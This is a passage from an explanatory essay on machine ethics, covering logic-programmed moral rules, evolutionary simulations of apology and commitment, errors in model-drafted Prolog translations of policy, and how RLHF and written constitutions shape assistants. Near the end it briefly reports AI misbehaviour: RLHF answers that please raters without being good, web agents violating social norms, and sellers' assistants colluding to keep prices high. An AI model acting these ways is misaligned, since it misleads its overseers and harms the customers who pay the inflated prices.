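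excused(P) :- compensated(P).
```

With only the first line, the agent plays Tit for Tat. The second line makes an exception for a partner who has paid compensation, which stops an accidental defection from starting a cycle of retaliation. If agents without the second line could copy it from more successful neighbours and keep the rest of their programs, a single moral exception could spread through the population. An observer could also read each agent's reasons at every stage.

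Pereira and Saptawijaya had built parts of a combined system, but not the whole. For individual agents, they had three logic-based systems, ACORDA, QUALM and Evolution Prospection Agents, the last of which Pereira and Han used to recognise intentions. For groups, Pereira and his colleagues had separate simulations in which some agents recognised intentions, made commitments or apologised. Agents in those simulations recognised intentions using Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities from evidence. The researchers describe evolving strategies through rule-based updates as possible future work.

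The simulations still suggest why connecting the two approaches would be useful, because the abilities depended on one another. Apology alone did not produce high levels of cooperation, since fake apologisers accepted compensation from others but never gave any. Apology worked much better when players first had to commit to cooperating. A designer who gave each agent an apology rule and tested the agents one at a time wouldn't discover this.

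Pereira and Saptawijaya also ask whether findings about individuals in small groups carry over to evolving populations, and vice versa. They cite work showing that this holds for certain learning methods in a broad class of situations, but it is an open question which cognitive abilities it holds for. They are more confident about human morality, which they think must have evolved through both individual thought and group life. They draw on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that groups of prehistoric hunters punished bullies and cheats, and that people who could anticipate this and restrain themselves did better. On his account, a conscience is partly an ability to predict what the group will punish. To make such predictions, an agent would need both a model of the rules and a population that enforces them.

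In most evolutionary models, agents have no reasons for what they do, which is a weakness. Fully combining rules with evolution would correct this, but another weakness would remain, because payoffs would still determine which reasons survive. If partisan agents did better than impartial ones, partisanship would spread through the population, even though the agents could argue well for it.

### Turning moral text into logic

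Sadri spent two months translating about 50 pages of the British Nationality Act by hand. A language model can draft a Prolog or answer set program from a page of text in seconds, and a solver then does the reasoning. This division of labour is attractive because language models handle loosely worded text well and solvers apply rules consistently. But a mistake in the translation affects every verdict that depends on it, and the solver's proof will look as rigorous as it would if the translation were correct.

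Some mistakes stop the program from running and are easy to catch, but the dangerous ones let it run. Suppose a model translates double effect into the rule about impermissible actions but writes `means_to(H,G)`, while the facts use `means(H,G)`. Many answer set solvers treat a condition as false if it appears in no fact or conclusion, though they may give a warning. The solver then can't derive that any action is impermissible, so it permits the push. A test that only checks whether the generated code runs would count this translation as a success.

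Small words can cause trouble too. A hospital's policy might say that a robot may give a painkiller only if a nurse has approved it. A model could translate this as:

```
may_give(P) :- approved(P).
```

On its own, this rule works, because negation as failure makes the painkiller forbidden whenever the program can't prove approval. But suppose another sentence of the policy leads to the rule `may_give(P) :- asked_for(P).` Now a patient who asks can have the painkiller without approval. "Only if" needs an integrity constraint that applies whatever other rules the program contains:

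```
:- may_give(P), not approved(P).
```

With this line, the solver returns no answer set if a patient asks without approval, which at least alerts the staff to a conflict in the policy. They would then have to decide whether a request is a second condition or an alternative to approval. The original text may not specify which, so a fluent translation could hide the fact that nobody has decided.

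A hospital can check a translation by running it on cases with known answers, especially pairs that differ in one fact. The trolley program should permit diverting the trolley and forbid pushing a person in front of it, and should change its answer about pushing if someone removes the fact that pushing uses that person as a means. GenEth also displays each learned principle in plain English, so the ethicist can check whether it matches what she meant. Neither check covers sentences for which nobody has thought of a case that would reveal an error.

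Turning a situation into facts is a separate problem. Dyoub and her colleagues' chatbot must first convert a conversation into statements such as `exploitEmotions(X)`. Whether a sentence exploits someone's emotions is itself a moral judgement, so if a language model classifies the sentence, the most contestable step happens before the readable rules are applied. The rules would then show what follows from that classification, but not the reason for it.

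### Where today's assistants fit

Developers train the large neural networks behind the AI assistants that most people use mainly by gradient-based learning, so these assistants are neither purely evolved nor purely rule-based. Gradient-based learning calculates how to change each weight to reduce an error. The lifeboat network improved because a mutation happened to produce a better second weight. Gradient-based learning would instead calculate that lowering this weight reduces the total for the case the network got wrong, and would lower it slightly at each step.

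Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to teach an assistant how to behave. People rank several answers to the same request, and the rankings guide further training. Tennant and colleagues place this method at the fully learned end of their continuum because nobody has to state a principle. It can pick up preferences that people find hard to put into words. For example, it has reduced toxic language without a definition that covers every toxic sentence. But it also has the problems of learned rewards, including answers that please the people who rank them without being good.

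Training an assistant with written principles brings it closer to a middle ground between encoding rules and evolving behaviour. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles. A model also compares pairs of answers by those principles, and its choices replace some of the human rankings. People write the principles, as they do when encoding rules, but the assistant ends up with trained weights rather than rules from which it must prove conclusions.

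AI developers' current documents combine firm rules with appeals to judgement. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains values and the reasons for them, and adds a short list of things that Claude should never do. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority when those of OpenAI, a business customer and a user conflict. Both documents resemble logic programs in having default rules, exceptions and priorities. Unlike a solver, which can't break an integrity constraint, a model trained on the sentence "never do this" may still do it.

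Knowing a norm is also different from following it while carrying out a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes CASA, a 2024 benchmark that tests sensitivity to cultural and social norms in online shopping and discussion forums. Models did much worse when acting as web agents than when they weren't, showing awareness of the relevant norms less than 10% of the time and violating them more than 40% of the time. Those models are now old and newer ones may do better, but a developer would still need to test how an assistant acts as well as how it answers questions about ethics.

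Some tools around an assistant are closer to rule encoding. For example, a bank could let an assistant draft a payment and have a separate program block any transfer above a limit. That program is a supervisor in the same sense as the trolley learner's. It works well because it can check the amount of the payment. A program to enforce a rule against manipulating customers would be much harder to write.

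Constitutional AI was also designed for one model with one set of principles, as *Internal vs. External* points out. Assistants acting for different people can each follow their instructions faithfully and still produce a result nobody wanted, or make a deal at someone else's expense. The Centre for Human Progress compares such deals to a cartel. Two sellers' assistants could learn to keep prices high by cooperating and retaliating against discounts. This would count as successful reciprocity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which doesn't include the customers who pay the higher prices.
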